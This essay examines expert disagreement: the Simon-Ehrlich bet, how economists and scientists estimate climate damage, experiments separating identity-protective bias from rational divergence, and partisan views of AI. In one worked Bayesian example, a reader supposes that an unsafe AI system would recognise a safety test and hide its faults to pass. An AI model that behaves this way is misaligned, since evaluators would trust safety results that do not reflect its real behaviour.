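In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich could pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their prices would fall by then. With the help of John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, at late September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if the basket cost less.

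The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by around 20 percent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

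HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the fall in the basket's real price at 36 percent. The cheque was for more than 36 percent of the original $1,000, apparently because the two men settled in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, so the $1,000 basket would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep its real value, but it cost about $1,004.

Several researchers have asked whether Simon was lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900, using the same five metals and adjusting for inflation. HumanProgress, which is sympathetic to Simon, repeated it with prices measured in hours of work at a blue-collar wage.

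| How prices are measured | Periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for inflation | 99 periods of 10 years, 1900–2008 | 38.4% |
| Adjusted for inflation | 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | 40.5% |
| In hours of work | 110 periods of 10 years, 1900–2019 | 54.2% |
| In hours of work, leaving out wars | 73 periods of 10 years, 1900–2019 | 69.9% |

Measuring prices in hours of work helps Simon because wages have risen faster than prices in general. A metal whose price keeps pace with inflation still becomes easier for a worker to afford. That matters for whether people are better off, but it doesn't show that the metal has become less scarce compared with other goods. Leaving out wars helps him too. The original bet would have been cancelled if the United States was at war on the final day, and HumanProgress counts the War on Terror as a war. Its years overlapped with a boom in metal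 prices after 2000.

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Ehrlich would have won 62 percent of the time. But their ten-year periods overlap heavily (1900–1910 and 1901–1911 share nine years), and 109 years of data contain only about eleven separate decades. With so few independent periods, 62 percent isn't clearly different from an even chance. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split.

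In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Emmett and Grabowski treated the bet as an investment in which Ehrlich bought a portfolio of metals and Simon bet against it. Their simulations gave Simon a 37 percent chance of winning, according to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). They also found that Ehrlich could have chosen a better portfolio with the information he had in 1980, but that a more diversified one would still have lost in that decade. The starting date hurt him because metal prices had mostly risen during the 1970s.

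Longer periods reduce the role of luck without removing it. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet that began in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper in real terms than at the start. Our World in Data finds no strong price trend in either direction since 1900, even though annual production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. This is better evidence for Simon than the bet itself, because such an increase in production should have made these metals much more expensive if growth were exhausting them.

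### What losing should have changed

Ehrlich was unmoved, and Meadows quoted him in a newspaper column as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well so far. He still expected the metals to become more expensive, but he was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb the harm people do to it.

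One ten-year bet should change a person's mind only a little. Suppose someone was 80 percent sure in 1980 that growth would soon make metals scarcer, and gave Simon a 40 percent chance of winning if that was true and 60 percent if it wasn't. After Simon won, that person should be about 73 percent sure. The size of the fall in prices deserves more weight than Simon's win alone, since Kiel and colleagues found that the 1980s were among the 15 worst of their 99 periods for Ehrlich's side. But metal prices can fall for many reasons, and they are almost no guide to the climate or the loss of species.

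But Ehrlich chose the metals and accepted the ten-year period, so he presumably expected scarcity to raise their prices in that time. He should at least have given up that belief. An objection to the test would also have been more convincing if made before he lost.

Other evidence against Ehrlich was stronger than the bet. *The Bet* (Sabin, 2013) points out that the famines and population collapse he predicted didn't happen, and that incomes and life expectancy rose across most of the world. In a 2011 interview, Ehrlich still expected society to collapse. He could reply that overshoot looks like success until the decline begins, as it does in the model in *The Limits to Growth*. But then rising prosperity can't count against the theory at any date, unless its supporters say in advance when the decline should start.

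Simon also avoided an unwelcome test. In 1995 he invited environmentalists to bet that any trend in human material welfare would get worse. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends over ten years, including temperature, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and the area of cropland per person. Simon refused, saying this was like betting on the condition of a running track when he had proposed betting on the athletes' times. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak calculated in 2021 that he would have lost on 11 of the 15.

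Simon's refusal was consistent with his theory. Cropland per person can shrink because farmers grow more on each hectare, which makes nobody worse off. But if only harm to people's current welfare counts, a decade of climate damage that hurts people later can't count against him. Simon regarded the state of the environment as a means to human welfare, while Ehrlich regarded it as an early sign of where welfare was heading, so they could not have found a bet that both considered fair.

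Sabin describes how American conservatives then cited the bet as a reason to dismiss warnings about climate change. He thinks that Ehrlich's failed predictions damaged the credibility of later scientists, and that Simon's relentless optimism discouraged people from solving real problems. He also notes that the air and water did become cleaner, as Simon liked to say, but partly because campaigners like Ehrlich had pressed for regulation. The argument continued after both men had died. Ehrlich died in March 2026, and that December, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) attacked a scientific journal for praising him as a visionary without discussing his support for coercive sterilisation.

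### How much damage warming would do

Economists and natural scientists have also disagreed in their numerical estimates of the economic damage global warming would do. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed nineteen experts and found an enormous difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, printed the answers of the eighteen who completed this part of the survey. The table shows the average of each group's middle estimates of the loss of world output.

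| | People | 3°C warmer by 2090 | 6°C warmer by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.4% | 5.5% |

The group sizes come from matching the individual answers to the published averages. For the last group, the individual answers give figures slightly different from the 1.5 and 3.9 percent that Roughgarden and Schneider report.

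This famous comparison therefore rests on two natural scientists, one of whom expected a loss of 5 percent from 3°C of warming and the other 21 percent. The environmental economists' average comes from one estimate of 16.3 percent and two of less than 2 percent. Sixteen of the eighteen experts expected a loss of 5 percent or less. A few respondents were far more worried than the rest, but the survey can't show how natural scientists in general differed from economists.

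Leaving aside the most extreme answers, people who expected more damage also tended to place a larger share of it outside the national accounts, in losses such as human life and biodiversity. One possible reason for the disagreement is that economists who expected little damage were thinking mainly of farms and factories, not of the systems that ecologists consider irreplaceable.

Roughgarden and Schneider put the experts' estimates into DICE, Nordhaus's model for weighing climate damage against the cost of cutting emissions. In the original version, the best carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 per ton of carbon. When they drew damage estimates at random from the range the experts had given, the median tax was about $23 and the average about $40. An ecologist could accept an economist's method and still favor a very different policy because they disagreed about the damage.

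In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University, ran a larger survey of economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* reports that they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10 percent of world output. This is close to the average estimate that natural scientists gave for the same warming in Nordhaus's first scenario. For a second survey, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists and received 738 replies. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports that they expected climate change to slow the world's economic growth and increase inequality, and that they were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier.

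These were climate specialists who chose to answer, whereas Nordhaus's group included prominent economists from other areas, so the change may reflect who took part as well as what economists had learned. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, asked several hundred experts, including economists and climate scientists, how likely climate change was to cause very large losses, and used their answers to estimate the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide. The estimate was about $300 or more based on the climate scientists' answers and about $170 based on the economists'. It fell to $80 to $100 when he excluded outliers and counted only respondents who were confident of their answers. Both professions' answers implied a figure well above the roughly $40 that the US government had been using.

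Some of the remaining gap concerns tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes in a way that is hard to reverse. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that economists typically assume the climate will cross no tipping point before 2100, although climate scientists had warned that it could cross several. Economists have made similar criticisms, including Stern (2013), who argues in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* that many economic models come close to assuming that the damage will be modest and to excluding catastrophe altogether.

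### Papers by mixed teams

Economists and ecologists have twice tried to write down what they agree on. In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues from both fields published "Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment" in *Science*. They examined the claim that countries pollute more as their economies start to grow, but clean up once they become rich. They accepted it for pollutants that do local harm soon after release, such as sulphur dioxide and sewage. They found no evidence of this pattern for carbon dioxide, which harms other countries and later generations, or for stocks such as soil and forests. They therefore concluded that growth was no substitute for environmental policy.

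The economists conceded that the environment limits the economy and that damage to it can be irreversible. The ecologists conceded that the earth's carrying capacity for people isn't fixed, because it depends on technology and on what people choose to consume. The team didn't say how close the world was to any limit, but suggested paying attention to resilience, which is how much disturbance an ecosystem can take before it changes into a different state.

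The second paper, "Are We Consuming Too Much?", appeared in an economics journal in 2004. Arrow was again the first author, and this time Ehrlich and Schneider were among the eleven authors. They proposed testing whether a society is living sustainably by adding up the value of everything that contributes to present and future well-being, including machines, skills and natural resources, and checking whether the total per person is falling.

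A hypothetical country has total wealth of $200 billion. In one year it adds $20 billion in machinery and education and loses $15 billion in forests and minerals, so its wealth grows by 2.5 percent. If its population grows by 3 percent, wealth per person falls, and the country fails the test even though its economy may be growing.

When Arrow and colleagues applied the test to real data, sub-Saharan Africa and the oil-producing region of the Middle East and North Africa failed, while the United States, Britain and China passed. They found some support for the view that even rich countries were saving too little for the future, but the clearest danger was that some of the poorest countries were not replacing what they used up. Neither Ehrlich's admirers nor Simon's would have expected this conclusion.

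Economists and ecologists can still disagree about the value the test assigns to nature. If the invented country's forests and minerals were worth $25 billion, because nothing could replace what the forests do, its wealth would have fallen by $5 billion instead of rising. That value has to reflect how easily people could find a substitute, which is what Solow and Daly disagreed about. Arrow and colleagues also had to leave out many natural systems, including most biodiversity, for lack of usable figures, so their calculation was least complete for the losses that ecologists fear most.

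### Fields, countries and politics

Surveys show that researchers' views on growth differ by field, but the divide is not simply between economists and natural scientists. In *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, King, Savin and Drews surveyed 789 people in late 2021 who had published on policies to limit climate change. They sorted respondents by asking whether continued growth is essential for life satisfaction, whether it is needed to pay for environmental protection, and whether rich countries may have to give up growth so that poor people can reach a fair standard of living.

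Of those who answered all three, 27 percent favoured "green growth", the view that growth is desirable and compatible with environmental goals. Another 28 percent favoured "degrowth", a planned reduction of consumption and economic activity in rich countries. The other 45 percent were in between. King and colleagues call this position "agrowth", which means being neutral about growth and judging policies by their results.

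| Field | People | Favour green growth |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, mathematics and computer science | 93 | 37% |
| Economics | 226 | 34% |
| Natural sciences | 110 | 28% |
| Environmental studies | 111 | 26% |
| Environmental social science, including ecological economics | 70 | 15% |
| Other social sciences | 154 | 15% |

Two thirds of the economists did not favour green growth. The 6-point difference between them and the natural scientists has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The natural scientists in this sample work on climate policy, though, so ecologists who study endangered species might answer differently. Only about 5 percent of the people invited took part.

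The researchers' views varied more by country of origin than by field. Only 14 percent of those from the European Union favoured green growth, compared with more than half of those from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Scientific training probably doesn't vary enough between countries to explain this. Growth improves people's lives more in poor countries, so two researchers thinking of their own countries could give opposite answers and both be right.

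None of the three questions is about whether growth is physically possible, but an earlier survey came closer. In 2015 Drews and van den Bergh asked researchers from a wide range of fields whether growth in world output was compatible with keeping warming below 2°C, and when and why growth might end. *Scientists’ views on economic growth versus the environment* (2017) reports on the 814 who answered. Many of them said ideology, values and worldviews were important reasons for the disagreement, and their political orientation was consistently correlated with their views on growth. As with the economists whose research matched their politics, the correlation doesn't show whether the politics or the views came first.

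The respondents may also have been unusually committed to the subject. *Whither economics* (2017) reports a response rate of 12 percent overall and 22 percent among people invited because they had published in one environmental economics journal.

Training alone can't explain the divide, because some of the widest differences are within economics. King and colleagues found that ecological economists were among the most sceptical of green growth and environmental economists among the most favourable. Both groups study how the economy affects nature, but they start from different assumptions. Students who already doubt growth may choose ecological economics, or its courses may create the doubt. A survey taken at one time can't show which, as with the life scientists who saw more danger in nuclear waste.

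Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from people answering different questions. Metal prices and the health of ecosystems can move in opposite directions, so Simon could be right about copper while Ehrlich was right about the climate. When researchers have asked both professions the same question, as Pindyck did, the answers have differed by less than a factor of two. Some of that gap comes from different assumptions about what can replace nature, and there is little direct evidence to settle them. Values matter more when the question is whether growth is desirable. They seem to matter less for the choice of policy, at least for a carbon tax, which King and colleagues found that supporters of degrowth and of green growth considered about equally important.

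Nobody has tested directly for group loyalty in this dispute. Loyalty may explain why Ehrlich and Simon conceded so little in public, and why their admirers still celebrate or resent the bet. It explains the two professions as a whole less well. Economists who study the climate became more alarmed as research accumulated, even though this moved them closer to their critics, and Ehrlich co-wrote a paper that measured sustainability by an economist's method. Like most of the studies of economists, these surveys can't show whether expertise widens the gap.

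## How to tell identity protection from rational divergence

Economists and ecologists often disagreed because they made different assumptions about what could replace nature. People with different assumptions can move further apart as they learn more, even if nobody is protecting a group identity. A gap that widens with knowledge is therefore not evidence of bias on its own. To test for bias, researchers need situations in which identity-protective cognition and rational divergence predict different behaviour.

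### Two readers and a safety test

Two readers give even odds that a new AI system is safe, then learn that it has passed a safety test. How much this should change their odds depends on how likely safe and unsafe systems are to pass. Both readers think a safe system would pass with probability 0.8. The first puts the probability for an unsafe system at 0.4. The second puts it at 0.9, because he thinks an unsafe system would recognise the test and hide its faults.

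Out of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, the first reader expects 80 safe and 40 unsafe systems to pass, so for this reader the probability that a passing system is safe is 80/120, or 0.67. The second reader expects 80 safe and 90 unsafe systems to pass, which gives 80/170, or 0.47. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The table applies it to other results too.

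| Probability that the system is safe | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one pass | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| After three passes in independent tests | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| After one failure | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The readers began with the same opinion, saw the same evidence and calculated correctly, yet they were 20 points apart after one pass and 48 points apart after three.

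Someone who knows little about AI would probably take a pass as good news, as the first reader does, so uninformed people would cluster around 0.67. The idea that a system might behave well only during a test comes from further reading. Other reading could have the opposite effect. A third reader who has learned about methods for catching such deception might think an unsafe system has only a 0.2 probability of passing, and would put the probability that the system is safe at 0.80. Informed people would then range from 0.47 to 0.80. If two groups tend to read different things, the gap between them will grow with knowledge.

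Groups can be biased even if their members update correctly, because people may choose what to read, or which assumption to adopt, out of loyalty to their group.

Jern and colleagues showed that if two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, correct updating must move them in the same direction, however different their starting opinions. It can move them in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as whether an unsafe system would hide its faults.

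Even a classic demonstration of bias might reflect rational divergence. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting it deters crime and one suggesting it doesn't. Both sides became more confident in their original views. Jern and colleagues point out that an unbiased reader could do the same if she thought researchers tend to find what they expect and that most of them disagreed with her. She would then have reason to discount the study that contradicted her view and give more weight to the one that supported it.

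People do diverge in the way this theory predicts, but not as much. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues, this time with 314 American adults. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which belonged to two types. Some participants saw figures showing that the first type was more common, and others saw figures showing that the second was. In one condition, everyone then saw the same two conflicting test results. An ideal reasoner would have become more confident in whichever type was already likelier, going from 65 to 83 percent, so the two groups should have moved apart.

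In that condition, 45 percent of participants became more confident in their first opinion, compared with 31 percent in a control condition where the results should have changed nothing. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both. In a second experiment with 1,206 people, telling some participants that one of the answers would raise their own taxes had no significant effect on how they updated. An imaginary tax is a weak motive and has nothing to do with loyalty to a group, so the result is limited evidence about identity. It does show that people can update badly without a motive to do so.

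Rational divergence also has a limit. On standard assumptions, a rational person can't expect future evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction on average. Before the test, the second reader expects a pass with probability 0.85, which would lower her estimate to 0.47, and a failure with probability 0.15, which would raise it to 0.67. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5, her starting estimate.

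Suppose a student can predict that three years in a department will bring her round to its opinions. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under the standard theory, that change can't be rational, whatever her background beliefs are. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he argues that beliefs often do change in this predictable way as people sort into ideological groups. He has to reject the standard assumptions to defend these people as rational.

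### Taking prior belief out of the experiment

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, identity protection and rational divergence are hard to tell apart mainly because people usually already believe what they want to be true, as in the gun control experiment.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by fitting the evidence to each person's beliefs. In 2018 he asked Americans on an online marketplace for small tasks factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each person gave a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that never did, and they had to judge which. More accurate answers raised their chance of winning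 a $10 bonus.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million people and then reads a message that the answer is higher. If the source is truthful, the answer is above 60, and if it isn't, the answer is below 60. She has already said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so she learns nothing about the source from the message. She should trust the source exactly as much as if the message had been "lower".

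But people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. Thaler analysed the 987 people who passed his attention checks, and most of his tests left out those with no party preference. This difference in trust was clear on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans, and Thaler found it again in a new sample a year later. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted messages less than those that suited their party but more than those that didn't. People who gave a second guess also moved it more readily in their party's direction, which suggests that they meant what they said about the source.

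Education made little difference to the size of the bias. The experiment therefore supports motivated reasoning, but not the idea that educated people do more of it. An equal bias could still produce a wider gap among the well informed, because someone who reads more political news has more opportunities to apply that bias.

The design depends on people's first guesses being what they really think. If a Republican hurriedly guesses 60 but would have said 65 after some thought, a message that the true answer is higher should look more credible to her on reflection. Thaler accepts that this could produce his result. He replies that people spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8). That makes it unlikely that they thought harder about one kind, but they could have reconsidered their guesses in both cases. The experiment also can't show that loyalty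 is the motive. A Democrat might want to believe that crime fell under Obama because she likes him, regardless of what her friends would think if she doubted it.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski created the identities themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how they gave participants a sham personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements favoured Spain, such as a claim that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece. Because assignment was random, members of Team Spain should have known no more about Spain than anyone else.

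*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026) separately measures how well people tell true statements from false ones and their threshold for accepting a statement as true. It reports that the 1,411 participants in two experiments had a lower threshold for statements that favoured their own team. Differences in knowledge can't explain this, so identity alone seems able to change what people accept as true.

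The motive is less certain. A person who has just learned that she belongs on Team Spain may have Spain's achievements in mind, which could make a favourable claim seem more plausible even if she doesn't care whether it is true. She may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. People with no stake in Spain's Nobel Prizes and no evidence about them have little reason to resist a nudge. An expert who has studied a question for years has plenty of evidence, which could make the effect smaller, but she also has a reputation among her colleagues, which could make it larger.

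### Whether knowledge or thought increases the bias

Experiments with random teams show that identity can bias judgement, but the climate surveys also raised the question of whether bias is stronger among people who know more. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed a test for this in Germany. Participants judged 20 statements about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer suited the left for half of the statements and the right for the other half. For example, the Arctic had about a third more summer ice in 1980 than it has now, which suits the left, and building an electric car takes more energy than building a conventional one, which suits the right. Someone who does better on one half than on the other counts as biased in that direction.

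In the main sample of 1,359 people, the size of the bias had a correlation of 0.15 with political knowledge and 0.01 with education. The first figure fits identity-protective cognition better than the deficit account, but political knowledge explains only about 2 percent of the variation in bias. Neither the bias test nor the knowledge quiz was very reliable, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction would raise it to roughly 0.23, which is still modest.

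The test also can't separate bias from differences in what people have learned. A Green party supporter who reads a lot about melting ice will know the Arctic answer, but may never have seen the figures for cars. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show which mental process produced the answers. They dropped 12 of their 30 candidate statements because political orientation or political knowledge didn't predict people's answers as expected. Choosing statements this way guarantees some link between politics and the bias score, and it may have affected the link with knowledge too.

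Their results on party loyalty are useful because Germany has several parties, so people with similar values often support different ones. Values such as concern for sustainability, tradition and limiting immigration explained about 44 percent of the variation in the direction of bias. Adding party explained only another 2 percent. That suggests people are defending their values more than their party. However, one of the value questions asked whether climate change worried them, which is close to asking about the disputed facts.

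A summary in the National Science Foundation's public archive describes two similar studies, one on political misinformation and one on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation. People who were better at reasoning puzzles were also better at telling true claims from false ones. But none of the 15 traits measured was reliably linked to how strongly people favoured their own side.

The people these studies compare may differ in much besides knowledge. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook instead varied how much participants could think. Americans rated six short arguments, three supporting human-caused climate change and three opposing it. Some had to remember a pattern of dots while reading and answer within 28 seconds. Others could take as long as they liked. If people use reasoning to defend their party, those with time to think should have been more partisan.

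Time to think increased the influence of people's existing beliefs about climate change. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, it didn't increase the influence of party in either study. When they had time, people who accepted human-caused climate change agreed less with arguments against it, by about 8 points on the rating scale, while those who denied it agreed more, by 10 to 13 points. The same split appeared among Republicans, where agreement with these arguments fell by about 6 points for those who accepted the science and rose by about 14 for those who denied it.

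Thinking had no clear effect on ratings of the arguments that supported climate science. Bago and colleagues suggest that most people had heard those arguments before and had an answer ready. A further survey of 4,733 people fits this, because the less familiar an argument was, the more thinking had strengthened the influence of prior belief.

This is good evidence against one mechanism, in which people think hard to side with their party, but it doesn't show that participants were thinking fairly. As Bago and colleagues acknowledge, someone who compares a new argument with what she knows could give the same ratings as someone who looks for excuses to keep her opinion. Only about 15 percent of participants denied human-caused climate change, so the figures for that group are imprecise. Party also had some influence on ratings apart from any effect of thinking, and it may have shaped people's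 beliefs long before the experiment.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured wishes and beliefs separately. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and then judged the methods of an invented study of it. Only some of them knew what the study had found. Both beliefs and wishes affected their judgements. That is probably the most realistic answer, but it leaves open how much people's support for a policy came from believing that it works, and how much that belief came from their support.

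### Paying people to be accurate

A survey can also show a gap in beliefs that isn't there. Some partisans may knowingly give false answers that support their side, which researchers call cheerleading. In that case neither biased nor rational reasoning explains the gap, and paying people for correct answers should shrink it.

Paying people to be accurate shrinks the partisan gap in belief, though by amounts that vary widely between studies. In four experiments with 3,364 people, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 2023) found that small payments reduced the gap in belief in news by about 30 percent, mostly because people became more willing to accept true stories that favoured the other side. When they instead paid people to identify stories that their own side would like, people became less accurate, so wanting to please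 a group can interfere with judging what is true.

Partisans may already know the truth about a news story without admitting it. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that paying people for accuracy had often reduced partisan bias considerably in earlier studies, which mostly used claims already in circulation. They therefore used 20 statements based on academic findings that few people would have heard of, and reversed half of them to make them false. The partisan gap shrank by about a third when participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, but by only about a fifth in a different sample where the stakes were $1.50. Without payment, people in the $1.50 sample accepted 63 percent of the true statements that suited their side and 33 percent of those that didn't. With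 payment, the figures were 64 and 39 percent.

A third study by Stein and colleagues tested whether people who had no idea of the answer were guessing based on their politics. Participants could reject any statement without penalty, and some stood to lose three times as much for accepting a false statement as they could gain for accepting a true one. People who were guessing should have rejected most statements in that condition. A large partisan gap remained, which suggests that many felt confident of their answers.

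In *Do you really believe that?*, Farjam and Bravo (2024) asked 902 Americans whether temperatures in the United States had risen drastically over the past century, or whether areas with more Black residents had more crime. Democrats agreed more with the first statement and Republicans with the second. Participants then estimated official figures on the same topic, earning up to $2 for accuracy. The parties' estimates differed significantly on homicide but not on temperature.

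This evidence doesn't establish that Republicans only pretend to doubt global warming. The paid question was about the number of degrees, while the unpaid one was about whether the rise was drastic. People who agree on the number can still disagree about whether the rise is drastic. Neither question mentioned human causes, which is where the parties disagree most.

Payment can identify answers that people don't believe, but it can't show how they formed the beliefs that remain. Identity-protective cognition is supposed to work without people noticing, so someone engaged in it would bet on the wrong answer in good faith, as would someone who had reasoned well from bad sources. Stein and colleagues also note that some participants may have answered as they thought a social scientist would, in which case the real gap is wider than the paid answers suggest.

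### Signs to look for in experts

Nobody can randomly assign experts to rival schools of thought, and small payments won't change what experts say in public. But experts leave records of what they believed, what they predicted and where they worked. The table lists five things to look for.

| Sign | What identity protection predicts | What rational divergence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Views on logically unrelated questions | They match the group's positions | They vary separately unless an assumption or source links them |
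| Response to evidence whose meaning was agreed beforehand | Experts find a new reading when the result is unwelcome | Experts move in the direction they said they would |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Errors favour the group's view, mainly on questions it cares about | Errors follow from stated assumptions, whichever side they favour |
| Change of group or employer | Views soon follow, without new evidence | Views change only if the expert learns something |
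| Stating the other side's case | The account is weak or distorted | Opponents recognise the account as their own |

Bundled beliefs are easy to observe but don't always indicate identity protection. Stolp and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between the direction of people's bias on climate and on security, two subjects with little logical connection. But someone who gets all her information from one newspaper will tend to repeat its mistakes on both. Experts may also hold a general assumption, such as that societies adapt quickly to shortages, which reasonably affects their views on many questions. Bundled beliefs are stronger evidence of identity protection if people on both sides agree in advance that the questions are unrelated, and if the views still go together among experts who use the same sources.

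If people agree beforehand on what the evidence would mean, they should move in the same direction when they see it, which removes the usual excuse for diverging. Experts who can't agree can at least write down their own assumptions. If the second reader of the safety test did this, she would have to accept that a failure should raise her estimate of safety to 0.67, since she expects unsafe systems to hide their faults. If she dismisses a pass as a trick and also treats a failure as proof of danger, her estimate falls whatever the result, which no consistent set of assumptions allows.

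This sign can mislead when a result brings unexpected information. The way a system failed might reveal a danger that neither side had considered, or someone might find a real flaw in the test. From outside, an honest discovery looks much like an excuse. Gelpí and colleagues found that people also update too little on questions they don't care about, so an expert's stubbornness on a contested question needs to be compared with how much she updates on a neutral one.

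Forecasts test whether an expert is right, and only indirectly whether she is biased. The direction of her errors is better evidence of bias than their number. In Thaler's experiment, people trusted messages that reinforced their existing errors more than messages that corrected them, but only on topics where they had a motive. An expert should therefore be suspected of bias if her mistakes favour her own side on contested questions but neither side on others. However, many forecasts can fail for the same reason. Someone who predicted in 1980 that the prices of five metals would rise made something closer to one forecast than five. Forecasts for next year may also be useless for judging a dispute about the next fifty years, if both sides' assumptions lead to the same short-term predictions.

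Changing employers is the closest everyday equivalent to Hubeny and colleagues' random teams, but it is far from random. People often move because their views have already changed. A new job also brings new colleagues, data and sometimes confidential information, any of which could change an honest person's mind. Timing helps separate these cases. If an expert's published views shifted before she left, the change may have caused the move. If they shifted within weeks of her arrival and she can't say what she learned, loyalty is a better explanation, though she may only be saying what her employer wants to hear. Comparing her public statements with her anonymous answers would help show whether she believes what she says. It would also be telling if outsiders could predict her new view from the employer's name alone, for the reason Dorst gives.

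Researchers could test whether experts can state the other side's case by asking them to write it and seeing whether opponents can tell it from a real supporter's work. Farjam and Bravo tried something simpler, paying people to guess an opponent's estimate. Democrats and Republicans both expected a much wider gap between their estimates on temperature than there was. Misjudging opponents like this suggests that a person has rejected a view without knowing what it is. Judging them accurately is weaker evidence, because a skilled partisan may study the other side closely in order to defeat it. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research in which highly prejudiced people paid close attention to information that contradicted their stereotypes so that they could explain it away. Experts may also misjudge each other simply because they trained in different fields and have never read each other's best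 work.

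## Artificial intelligence and the general public

AI may still offer a chance to see whether knowledge widens a party gap only after an issue becomes partisan. It is too late to survey Americans about climate change before party leaders took sides, but pollsters started asking about AI when neither party had a clear position on it. Since 2023, Democrats seem to have replaced Republicans as the more worried party. No published study seems to have tested whether the party gap on AI is wider among people who know more.

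### Which party worries more

Republicans used to be warier of AI than Democrats. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) describes a June 2018 survey in which Republicans were among the groups less supportive of developing AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, also cites evidence that liberals viewed AI more favourably than conservatives did.

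The best record of the change comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican lead in concern at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, although Pew's figures imply 13 points for 2023.

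Both parties became more worried between 2021 and 2023, as the release of ChatGPT put AI constantly in the news. After that they moved in opposite directions, so the national average barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

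The Republican decline overlaps with Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025. His administration has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight, so Republicans may have followed their leaders. But the figures for 2023 and 2025 alone can't show whether Republicans changed their minds before or after the election.

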